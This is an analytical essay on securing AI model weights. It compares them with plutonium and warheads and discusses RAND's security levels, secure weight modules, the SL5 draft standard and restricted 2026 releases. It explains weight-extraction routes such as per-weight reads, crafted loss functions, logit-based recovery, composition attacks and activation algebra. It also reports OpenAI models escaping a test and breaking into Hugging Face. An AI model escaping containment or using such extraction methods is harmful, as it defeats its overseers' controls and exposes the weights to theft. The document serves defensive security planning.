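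Evidence from the plant supports both sides of the comparison with AI. Operators have kept people working with plutonium every day under strict access rules, which contradicts the idea that such rules work only in a vault. But the thefts happened where people handled material routinely, as the critics would expect. Someone who sent out a weights file in small pieces among ordinary traffic would be copying Smirnov's method, with the network's normal volume hiding the theft as the allowance for processing losses hid his.

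### Warheads outside the vault

Warheads have serial numbers, so an inventory of them should be exact. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota took six cruise missiles out of storage for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The Air Force was retiring this type of missile, and such flights had become routine. The missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but all six had nuclear ones. Several crews handled them without making the checks that would have revealed the mistake. The missiles stood overnight on a B-52 bomber without the guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana the next day and waited there for hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads.

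For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the warheads knew that they had left storage. The checks on the way out failed, although the storage building worked as designed and no thief was involved. Those checks depended on each crew treating an ordinary transfer as though it might be exceptional. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because the same people would probably have looked more closely if they had moved missiles only once a year.

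Still, anyone who had seized those missiles would have had trouble setting them off because of use control, the devices and procedures that keep someone who has a weapon from firing it without authorization. The best known device is the permissive action link, a lock built into the weapon that blocks the firing system until someone enters the right code. More advanced versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The codes are kept apart from the weapon and released through the chain of command, so the crews who guard and move it cannot use it on their own authority. Many warheads also contain sensors that prevent arming until they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

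Use control has not covered every weapon in the same way. American ballistic-missile submarines, for example, relied for decades on crew procedures instead of coded locks in the warheads. Use control also protects the weapon better than the material, because a thief with time and expertise could take a warhead apart and try to build a cruder bomb from its plutonium or uranium. This is why armies still guard locked weapons heavily.

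Model weights have no built-in equivalent of a permissive action link, so a thief with an unencrypted copy can run it without an unlock code. Encryption with the key held elsewhere comes closest. But a warhead stays locked for its whole service life unless a government decides to use it, whereas an ordinary server has to keep the weights decrypted for as long as the service runs.

### Plant, warhead or vault

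The vault rules suit an encrypted backup or a retired model that nobody runs. A copy of the weights in another company's data centre is like a deployed warhead in that both have left the owner's store, but the warhead, unlike the copy, is not in use.

Model weights in use are most like plutonium in a processing plant. Authorised people and machines need access to them for normal work, and a theft can look like that work. The plant's controls on employees carry over fairly well. An AI company can limit the number of staff with access, require a second person for unusual steps and put a barrier between workers and the weights, as a glovebox does with plutonium. The plant's human pace does not carry over, because most loads of the weights happen with nobody present.

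The plant also has a physical advantage over any data centre, because theft leaves less material behind while copying leaves the file intact. A plant can shut down, clean out its pipes and start the next year from a fresh measurement. A company that reloaded every server from a clean file would learn nothing about copies already taken.

A network device can count the bytes leaving an AI company exactly, whereas plutonium accountants work with errors of 1 per cent because plutonium sticks to pipes and is hard to measure in acid, powder and waste. But the company may not know what the bytes contain, since a customer's answer and a piece of the weights can look alike once encrypted.

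The nuclear industry also protects its material by having few such plants. IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* lists only five countries with civil plants that separate plutonium from power-reactor fuel: France, Russia, Japan, India and China. Lyman would go further and forbid large-scale plutonium processing unless operators can give highly credible assurance that they would detect a significant diversion in time. Electricity companies could operate under such a ban because most reactors run on low-enriched uranium and need no separated plutonium. A company that sells access to a frontier model has no comparable substitute for the model's weights.

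## The case that weights can be used without being readable

A company that has to keep its weights in service can still limit who can read them. Customers of commercial models already send and receive text while the weights stay on the server. RAND's 2024 report extends this arrangement to the company's own engineers, researchers and programs. On this view, critics should count the people and programs with read access, not every contact with the weights. That number has to stay small, though millions of customers and thousands of servers may use a model every day.

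The case depends on constrained interfaces, software or hardware that lets someone use the weights but not copy them out. RAND calls them "permitted interfaces" and describes a different design for each of the security levels SL3, SL4 and SL5. The designs for higher levels, which are meant to stop stronger attackers, rely less on the company's own software.

### Working with the weights at SL3

At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, as long as the copy gets the same protection. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorized staff lose direct read access, because anyone who can read the weights can easily copy them. RAND offers three alternatives to direct read access, and every route to every copy must use at least one of them or something equally strong.

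One alternative is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. The inference function takes text and returns only the next tokens or their scores, which rank the possible next tokens.

Fine-tuning runs an example through the model, calculates an error, and works backwards to find how each number along the way should change. These suggested changes are called gradients. RAND proposes splitting the work into two functions, open only to trusted researchers. The first takes the input in numerical form and returns the results of the model's final layer. The second takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the input. Researchers can then score the model's answers however they like on their own machines, and the gradients for the weights never have to leave the server.

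Reviewers have to look for more than functions that copy the weights outright, because a function can fail the test even when each call looks harmless. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. One call reveals one number, which is useless on its own, but a loop making a million calls a second would extract all of the imaginary trillion-weight model in under twelve days. Another example is a function that runs the model and reports its error, calculated with any formula (called a loss function) that the engineer supplies. An engineer could write a loss function that ignores the model's answers and returns weight number 5, then one that returns weight number 6, and so on.

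Even the inference function leaks a little if it returns scores. The model calculates its scores, z, by multiplying its last block of weights, U, by a list of internal numbers, h:

z = U h.

If h has 10,000 entries and the model has 100,000 possible tokens, U contains a billion weights, a thousandth of the imaginary model. Someone who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete sets of scores can work out the length of h and recover U, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. Researchers used this relationship to extract parts of an OpenAI model through its API. The method does not work for the other 99.9 per cent of the weights, which affect the scores through more complicated steps. At SL4, RAND recommends adding small random errors to the scores to make such calculations harder.

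Researchers often want to try things that no reviewed function covers. RAND's next alternative lets them run any code they like next to the weights, in an environment that limits total output. In its example, a server has one connection that only accepts code and data and another that returns results at up to 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND assumes that a person reads no more than about 100 bits a second, or 45 kilobytes an hour, so the limit is about nine times what one researcher could read. Researchers could still read tables and summaries with little trouble, but copying terabytes would take a very long time. RAND warns that the method may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous, since their weights could be copied out sooner.

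For the most flexible work, RAND suggests an isolated computer or network. Engineers there can run anything and see unlimited output, but the machines have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage or other electronic devices in or out. The weights are fully readable inside the room, but they are protected because a person can carry out so little in memory or on paper. RAND expects this setup to be expensive and hard to extend to many people, and expects that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device.

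### Who gets which kind of access

RAND's caps get tighter as the access gets more powerful:

| Kind of access | What limits copying | People allowed at SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Only text or scores come out | No cap; indirectly open to the public |
| Reviewed fine-tuning functions | Only final results and input gradients come out | Trusted researchers, no number given |
| Any code, with limited output | Cap on total output | 100 |
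| Direct access on an isolated network | No connections or devices | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | Approval of each copying operation | 20 |

The three numbers are judgements, and whether a large company could work within them is a separate question.

Whenever a company wants to set up a new data centre or duplicate a production model, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, have to approve a fixed number of copies beforehand. This suits constant use better than the nuclear practice of checking each removal against a list. People could decide once to run 1,250 copies, for example, and leave the access control system to enforce that limit on the servers.

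Other rules protect the interface. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and no outside service has access to the weights. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and no one can bypass this check. Without that rule the caps would offer little protection, since an engineer who could quietly rewrite a reviewed function would not need read access to copy the weights.

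RAND concedes that many existing workflows fit none of its alternatives. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model's internals produce its answers) gives the user full access to the weights. A company would have to rewrite those tools or move the work to the isolated network, where it would again protect the weights as a nuclear site protects plutonium, by limiting who enters the room and checking what they take out.

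### Replacing software with hardware at SL4

The SL3 functions are programs running on ordinary computers. An attacker who finds an unknown flaw in one of these programs may be able to take over the computer and read the weights directly. SL4 is meant to stop leading state-backed groups, which are likely to have a stock of such flaws, so at that level RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points.

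The company stores its weights only in protected setups, from single machines to whole data centres, that are physically separate from the outside world. Everything that crosses a setup's boundary has to go through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND suggests field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Where an interface rarely changes, the company could use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one job permanently. The hardware would handle simple requests for inference and, if necessary, for training or fine-tuning. An attacker who takes over an ordinary server can make it send any file, but a circuit that can only pass requests in and answers out has no command for sending files.

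If the boundary runs around the whole data centre, the imaginary company also has to watch only the small number of exits that its 1,250 copies share, and the thousands of transfers during fine-tuning stay inside. But the circuit checks only the form of an answer, so an attacker who controlled a server inside the boundary could disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies. The limit on total output is therefore still necessary, and at SL4 hardware enforces it on every connection.

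RAND adds confidential computing, in which a chip processes data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read. Only audited and signed code may run there, and that code decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the response. In 2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production. It also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more specialised service might. A company that sells its model through the big cloud platforms would probably need a different arrangement with them to meet those rules.

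### A device that cannot give up the weights

Banks and internet companies keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). These tamper-resistant devices use a key to sign or decrypt data on request, but no command will make them release the key itself. RAND's main proposal for production use at SL5 is to build something similar for AI models.

An ordinary HSM could hold the key to an encrypted weights file, but once a server had decrypted the file, the weights would be in that server's memory. RAND therefore wants the weights to exist only inside a device that runs and fine-tunes the model and does nothing else. The device would limit the choice of loss functions and other settings so that nobody could extract the weights with the number of requests it would normally receive in its lifetime. The hardware would enforce these limits, because checking the code's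 signature is not enough at this level. A tamper-proof enclosure would protect against physical attack. RAND asks for Level 6 of the American standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so the strength it intended is unclear. RAND also recommends consulting national security agencies.

RAND expected all production services to run on such devices, including public APIs, internal deployment and installations at customers' sites. If the devices could not handle initial training, the company would do it on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data could leave each month. Staff would load the finished weights into the devices inside that network, and no other storage device holding the weights could leave. Staff and customers could then use the model without being able to take the weights away, which is roughly the reverse of use control on a nuclear warhead.

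RAND considered this approach far more robust than its other designs. No individual or group could reach the weights except through a few fixed operations, and security would depend less on staff setting up systems correctly or following policy. But RAND knew of no existing version and had not settled difficult questions, including how much freedom to allow in fine-tuning, how devices would keep their weights synchronised during training, and how to stop anyone from reconstructing the weights from gradients and answers. RAND avoided measures that needed novel research, yet concluded that SL5 as a whole was not achievable in 2024.

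### How far the comparison with root keys holds

RAND cites root certificate authorities as evidence that a secret can be both well protected and widely used. When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site is genuine. The chain of signatures leads back to a root authority, one of a limited number of organisations that browser makers trust. Someone who copied a root authority's private key could sign certificates for false versions of almost any website. The authorities have largely kept these keys secret, although much of the internet depends on them.

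Root keys, though, are rarely used. Authorities generally keep them offline and bring them out under supervision to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which then sign the enormous numbers of certificates that websites use. A root key is therefore usually stored much like plutonium in a vault. An intermediate key in constant use inside an HSM is a better comparison with a deployed model. But an authority can revoke a stolen intermediate key and replace it, whereas nobody can revoke stolen weights.

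A typical root key of 4,096 bits takes up 512 bytes, while the one-byte version of the imaginary model takes up a terabyte, about two billion times as much. Signing with a key takes one short calculation inside one device, while a model's answer can take trillions of calculations across several accelerators, which exchange partial results throughout. Those chips must either all fit inside one protected enclosure or encrypt the data on every link between them. RAND leaves open whether one device should be able to copy the weights to another so that a company could add capacity quickly. An attacker who could impersonate the second device might use that function to export the weights.

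Keys also have the long record of safe use that Nevo found missing for AI models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Security Priorities* that research on AI inference has not caught up. A function that returns long, varied answers to any question is much harder to analyse than one that returns a signature of fixed length.

A hardware security module (HSM) stops an intruder from copying a secret but not from using it. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. They did not need to copy the private keys because they had broken into the systems that requested signatures. RAND acknowledges that its device would not prevent abuse of legitimate interfaces. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let an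 unauthorized group reach the company's Mythos Preview model. A company can cut off that kind of access once it finds out, but it cannot cut off access to a stolen copy, so separating use from copying is valuable even if some unauthorized users still get in.

### Secure weight modules

The 2024 proposal is now called the secure weight module and is part of a wider research agenda by Gekker and colleagues. They drew on interviews with more than 20 specialists and leaders from industry, government and civil society, and on a workshop that ranked possible projects. The module ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing, which companies can already begin to adopt, ranked fourth. Nevo, who also led the RAND study, is a joint senior author of the agenda, so it is better evidence of how the idea has developed than of independent support for it.

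Gekker and colleagues describe a device that stores the weights and performs every calculation with them inside one tamper-resistant boundary. The device would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions for an attacker to exploit. Confidential computing on ordinary chips, by contrast, depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The device's simpler design might also let engineers prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible, which they probably can't do for a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

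One part of the agenda is an accelerator that can only perform inference. Its memory would have a store that accepts the weights once and a working area for inputs, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections would let the chip calculate with the weights without moving them into the working area, and a separate monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected. This chip would do less than RAND's device, which was also meant to do fine-tuning. The company would have to protect the weights in some other way during training.

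Another part is an interface that limits how much each answer reveals. The module might return only the few most likely tokens instead of all the scores, hold back the model's reasoning text, add measured random errors, or watch for questioning patterns that suggest an attempt to reconstruct the model. Gekker and colleagues think the model and its interface may need to be designed together. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The agenda treats distillation as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI.

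The physical device may take the longest to build. Existing HSMs contain fairly simple cryptographic chips, but this module would have to enclose what is effectively a full GPU, ideally with a performance loss of less than 10 per cent. According to the agenda, leading firms expect tamper resistance against the strongest states to take between 18 months and four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from being ready for production. Its designers would also have to find a way to update its internal software without creating a vulnerability, and decide who holds the keys that prove a module is genuine.

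### The SL5 Task Force

An organised effort is also under way to reach RAND's highest security level, SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is working on how AI companies could put it into practice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, participants include decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers. A project leader's talk, *Security* (2025), described a group of about 40 people who wanted to make SL5 available to US labs within three years. The technical side alone now has about 100 people. Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of one of the task force's leaders, mentions standards, prototypes and advice to labs.

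The Task Force has since published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on steps that take years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to add security features. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is far from current practice if *Closing the AI Security Gap* is right that frontier companies are now roughly at SL3.

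The draft combines RAND's ideas by placing all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Any system that needs direct access to the weights, whether to train the model, run it or study its internal workings, must run in a smaller area of that network called a Weight Enclave. Other research happens on the wider network, where people and AI models can experiment more freely without direct access to the weights. Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need. To keep outputs small, a company could strip out reasoning text, combine results inside the enclave, or release only the plan of an experiment for less capable models to carry out elsewhere.

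The draft is stricter about code than RAND was in 2024. RAND let engineers run any code in an isolated room. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in the enclaves, and all code must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it goes in. Interpretability researchers would therefore have to prepare each analysis in advance, rather than adjusting their commands as they worked with the weights.

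Signed code can still leak weights when an attacker combines approved operations, which the draft calls a composition attack. Suppose one approved operation moves a block of weights into working memory and another returns the contents of working memory. Each is useful and harmless alone, but together they export the weights. Reviewers must therefore consider sequences of different functions as well as repeated calls to one function, the risk shown by RAND's example of reading one weight at a time. Thiergart and colleagues report that current confidential computing systems have no way to prevent composition attacks. They suggest either having the chip check the order of operations as well as each operation, or combining the necessary operations into larger units and verifying that no sequence of units can release the weights.

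Training across several sites is another unsolved problem. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that this could make such training impossible, and suggests moving training updates between sites once a day as a speculative alternative. It also leaves open whether long-distance connections can be secured against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

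Most importantly for a commercial company, the draft network has no systems that the public can reach. It is mainly intended for a lab whose models do much of its AI research, and the draft predicts that this work will become worth more than selling access to customers. A company could use its weights constantly on this network, but only for its own purposes. Serving the public at SL5 would still require something like RAND's device, which nobody has built.

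## The case for using the most dangerous weights less

Until someone builds a device that can serve a model to the public without exposing its weights, a company can still choose which models to offer. It could keep its most capable model on an isolated network, in a few buildings and for a few purposes, and sell customers a weaker one. On this view, a company chooses how widely its weights are exposed, and one that puts its best model on thousands of servers has decided that the income is worth the risk.

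Nuclear operators have faced a similar choice. Many research reactors used to run on highly enriched uranium, and since 1978 a US-led programme has helped convert dozens of them to low-enriched fuel. The converted reactors still work, though some perform less well, and their owners have less weapons material to guard.

### The argument for isolation

In 2024 RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. An attacker can probe every program that accepts outside traffic, and even carefully written programs turn out to have flaws. Over nine years, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". A company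 can remove the attacker's easiest route by disconnecting its network, without having to find every flaw first.

SL5 therefore requires weights outside production use to stay on a completely isolated network. At this level, security comes ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers may not plug in an outside device even to find a critical fault. RAND's experts argued most about measures like this, which would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

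Thiergart and colleagues would apply isolation model by model. Under their draft standard, a company sets a capability threshold, designates the models that pass it as "covered models", and keeps their weights inside the enclaves. Weaker models can run elsewhere, so much of the business could carry on as before. Staff would reach the isolated network only from sealed rooms, normally without windows and always without wireless devices or cameras. At least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. The rooms could be in San Francisco rather than next to the data centre.

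The draft takes its requirements for these rooms from US standards for places that hold intelligence secrets, which distinguish between storage and use. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in locked containers, but within five if they are left out. Weights on a running server would presumably always count as left out. The standards therefore allow a site to keep secrets in constant use if its guards can respond within five minutes.

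A 2025 article in AI Frontiers examined whether a "Manhattan Project for AI", a government-run effort like the one that built the atomic bomb, was feasible, but did not campaign for one. The project would need fortress-like data centres with armed guards, no outside connections, and separate compartments that few people could move between. It would also have to check where its computer parts came from and investigate every applicant, which can take months or years. By some counts nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, so many of the people the project wanted might never pass the checks. A later correction to the article explained that Nevo thought SL5 necessary only if the project was so strategic that top-priority state operations had to be kept out.

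The original Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for isolation. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and those at Los Alamos lived in a closed community under close surveillance. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. He could carry a design in his head and his notes, which nobody could do with a terabyte of weights. Isolation should therefore work better for weights than it did for bomb designs, as long as nobody gets a storage device out of the building.

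### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The closest real example also comes from Los Alamos. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. It also planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, review nuclear security uses selectively, and have researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

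Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a January 2026 visit, reports that an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos in May 2025 with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The delivery was more like a plutonium shipment than a download. The imaginary model's 1-terabyte version would fit on a drive smaller than a phone, so the guards were presumably there because of what the cases contained, not how much.

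Accounts differ on when Venado joined the classified network. In mid-May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as under way, but Vox dated it to August. If Vox is right, o3 may have spent up to three months on a less restricted machine. By 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado after the move.

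Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, while the weights stay on the Venado supercomputer. Among other things, they study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised how quickly people came to depend on the model. Venado has 2,560 accelerators, about a quarter as many as the imaginary company's service, and it also runs simulations of nuclear weapons.

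The case contradicts the strongest form of the argument from constant use, since people at three sites use a commercial model heavily on a network closed to the public. It is weaker evidence about protecting weights because OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025, so copies were also running on ordinary commercial servers, where they would have been easier to steal. The Los Alamos copy added another site where the weights were stored. Isolation there mainly protects the nuclear data that scientists give to the model, and the laboratory says it had always planned to move Venado to a secure network.

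The laboratory also received a finished model. If each new version has to arrive by courier, that can work a few times a year, but not for a company that moves its weights thousands of times during fine-tuning. The announcements do not mention who can read the weights file on Venado, or whether anything protects it while the model is running. No outsiders have published a test of the arrangement.

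Moving Venado to the secure network soon cut off several scientific projects that had been using it. According to Vox, this was a big reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less classified science. The laboratory could isolate the model and still serve its other scientists only by paying for more machines.

### Restricted releases in 2026

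Two companies have since restricted access to some of their most capable systems, though not by putting them on isolated networks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to a consortium called Project Glasswing, saying that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could do harm. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and reports that Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits.

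A short customer list should need far fewer servers. Suppose the credits bought output at $50 per million tokens, which would come to 2 trillion tokens, and suppose a server produced 5,000 tokens a second for all its users together. Then

2 trillion ÷ (5,000 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 13 servers running for a year.

The imaginary company needed 1,250 servers for its public service. Partners who paid for usage beyond their credits would raise the figure, but even ten times as many servers would be a small fraction of the original number.

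A restricted release would cut the number of servers from 1,250 to 13, but the number of staff with access would fall much less. The people who train the model, store its checkpoints, convert it to smaller formats and keep the cluster running do the same work for a dozen customers as for a million. They also handle the unusual copies, which add most to the risk of theft. The risk would therefore fall by a smaller proportion than the number of servers.

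The number of buildings holding the weights may not fall much either. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, three of the Glasswing partners, run platforms that offer other companies' models. If partners can choose where to use Mythos Preview, its weights may be in data centres belonging to several companies. The model also still accepts requests from outside. The unauthorized group that reportedly reached it through a contractor would have had much more trouble reaching a model on a network like Venado's.

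When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the strongest cyber functions to selected users instead of restricting the whole model. This may reduce misuse by customers, but it does little against theft. If a filter in front of the model blocks dangerous requests, the capability is still in the weights, and a thief who copies them gets it without the filter. If the model has been trained to refuse such requests, a thief can often reverse that with further training. If selected users get a separate version, the company has one more set of weights to guard.

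Meanwhile, the companies are using their own models more. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, were running at any one time on one internal platform. If each wrote 50 tokens a second for half the time, they would need 150 of the servers assumed above, over ten times as many as the Glasswing credits would pay for. This estimate is rough because some agents may use smaller models and most spend computing time on reading as well as writing. Even so, a company could turn away nearly all its customers and still have many copies of the weights in constant use.

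Internal use is easier to isolate than public service, because the users all work for the company. Running it on 150 servers would take 1,200 accelerators, about half as many as Venado has, though Venado's are older. The agents' work is difficult to isolate, because agents that write software need the company's code and test machines, and employees need to read the results. Thiergart and colleagues place such work on the wider isolated network. As a company gives more of its work to agents, more of its offices and staff have to move onto that network, so isolation will be more disruptive for a company that waits.

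### What isolation costs

Labs can cut a few uses of the weights with very little loss. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, and expected labs to bring them back into their data centres. Researchers can do most of the same work from a laptop that connects to the weights without storing them.

Keeping a finished model from the public is much more expensive, although the company doesn't lose all the income the model could have earned. Some customers will buy the older one instead, so the monthly loss is

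income with the new model − income with the old one.

A company that would earn $4 billion a month with the new model and $3.5 billion without it loses $500 million for each month of delay. The loss grows if a rival releases a comparable model and customers leave. The company could recover part of the loss by using the isolated model to train a weaker one for sale. But Thiergart and colleagues count a covered model's outputs among the assets to protect, and a product trained on those outputs passes on some of the model's abilities.

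Commercial pressure already affects smaller decisions. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring tests of its newest models. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees, who spoke anonymously, said that the company added no security measures. Their complaint was about monitoring tests, not guarding weights, but managers who will not delay a release to monitor its tests are unlikely to cancel one to have fewer copies of the weights.

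Research would also slow down. Besides banning interactive coding in the enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data, including training data, test questions and code, to wait in a separate staging area until it clears automatic checks, with people reviewing what the checks flag. They require this because an attacker could hide instructions or poisoned examples in any of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede in the draft that the best available checks cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. Researchers who now download a dataset and try it the same afternoon would have to plan ahead.

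Outsiders also lose the ability to test the model and use it for defence. Academics without clearance could not try it, and a company could not learn from the mistakes that customers find. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, reported OpenAI's objection three weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company should not be among "the sole determinants of who gets access" and defences should not be only for the biggest firms. OpenAI opened its programme of less restricted models to vetted government bodies at every level, including state and local offices.

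An incident in July 2026 provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safety controls blocked the work because the evidence was full of attack code. The team used a Chinese model with published weights instead. Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military, concludes that restrictions limit defenders but not attackers, who use whatever works. The controls were filters on models already on sale, but a model on an isolated network would not have helped the team either. However, if OpenAI had run the test on a network with no outside connections, its models would have had no ordinary route to Hugging Face.

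Restraint by one company also achieves less if others don't follow. Anthropic's limits protect its own weights, but once a rival sells a model with similar abilities, a state that wants them can try to steal the rival's weights. A government project would not solve this problem by itself, since the American and Chinese companies that AI Frontiers lists as the project's competitors could all keep training models and putting them on public servers.

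## How many people and programs need direct access

A plan to limit access to weights in constant use has to specify how many people and programs must still be able to read them. If only a few dozen need access, a company can monitor them about as closely as a plant monitors the people who handle plutonium, however many customers the model has. If thousands need access, the case against treating weights like vaulted fissile material largely holds.

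### The low tens, or many more

Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company aggressively cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The group consisted of eight senior security staff and six other senior people from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, six government information security staff working on national security, six prominent people from the security industry, and two insider threat specialists. RAND did not say which experts took which side.

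Those objections are separate. Cutting access is unnecessary if other defences already stop insiders, infeasible if the work cannot continue with fewer people, and unjustified if the lost work matters more than the reduction in risk.

The case for a small number is partly arithmetic. Suppose that in any year one authorized person in a thousand would steal the weights, for money, out of conviction or under threat. That rate is invented, but it shows how the risk grows with the number of people:

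| People with access | Chance that at least one would steal | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 170 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The middle row is the total of RAND's three numerical caps at SL3, assuming nobody is counted under more than one. The last column matters where a company requires two people for every sensitive step, because a thief then needs an accomplice. Cutting the group from 1,000 people to 20 makes it about 30 times less likely to include a thief and over 1,000 times less likely to include two, so the two-person rule works far better in a small group.

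The table treats people as independent, which understates the company's risk. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee will look for another, and RAND's list of attacks includes training agents before they apply for the job. A large staff gives the service more people to approach and is harder to vet. RAND wants extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, so 20 people would need 40 screenings a year and 1,000 people would need 2,000.

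### Which jobs need to read the weights

Whether direct access can be limited to a small number of people and programs depends on the work. Besides the debugging and interpretability tools that RAND flagged, the work includes engineers converting models to other formats, making them faster and moving them between sites. RAND did not assess these jobs individually, so the following assessment is inferred from how the work is done.

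Making a model faster takes the least access. An engineer who rearranges the calculations to suit a chip needs to know the size and order of the blocks of weights but generally not their values, because a block of random numbers usually takes as long to multiply as a real one. A few techniques do depend on the values. For example, many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their blocks for each token, so their speed depends partly on which blocks they use. A reviewed function could easily supply statistics about this.

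A program that converts a model to a smaller format has to read all the weights, but no person does. Two people can approve the program, run it on a machine that nobody can log in to, and have it write the result directly back to protected storage. Engineers can then judge the smaller model by its answers. This is awkward for researchers who invent new formats, because they may change the program several times a day and would need approval each time. They could do most of that work on models with published weights and bring only the finished method to the secret models.

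People who move weights to a new site need to be able to start a copy, but they don't need to see what is in it. The sending machine can encrypt the file, and a key system can release the key only to a receiving machine that proves its identity. Requiring several signatures for each move adds little work if a company opens a data centre a few times a year. The remaining weakness is at the destination, where another company's staff may run the machines.

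Direct access is harder to replace in debugging. When a training run produces nonsense, engineers can learn a lot from summaries, such as the average and largest value in each block of weights or the number of invalid entries. They can often reproduce the fault on a small model filled with random numbers. But some faults appear only at full scale, and someone may have to look at the memory of the machines that failed. Requiring a second person to approve that access slows the work. If 20,000 accelerators rent for $2 an hour each, a stopped run wastes $40,000 an hour, so a half-hour wait for approval costs $20,000. A company could afford that several times a week, but its staff would be tempted to skip the rule on a night of repeated failures.

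Interpretability is the hardest case. Researchers mostly study activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text. Suppose the imaginary trillion-weight model calculates 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token. At two bytes each, that is 2 megabytes per token, so the activations for a million tokens, about eight novels, fill 2 terabytes, as much as the model itself. A small cap on output would prevent researchers from taking those numbers away to study.

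Scores reveal only the model's last block of weights, but activations expose the others in much the same way. If a block W turns a list of numbers x into a list y, someone who records 10,000 independent pairs can set them side by side as the columns of two tables, X and Y, so that

Y = W X, and therefore W = Y X⁻¹.

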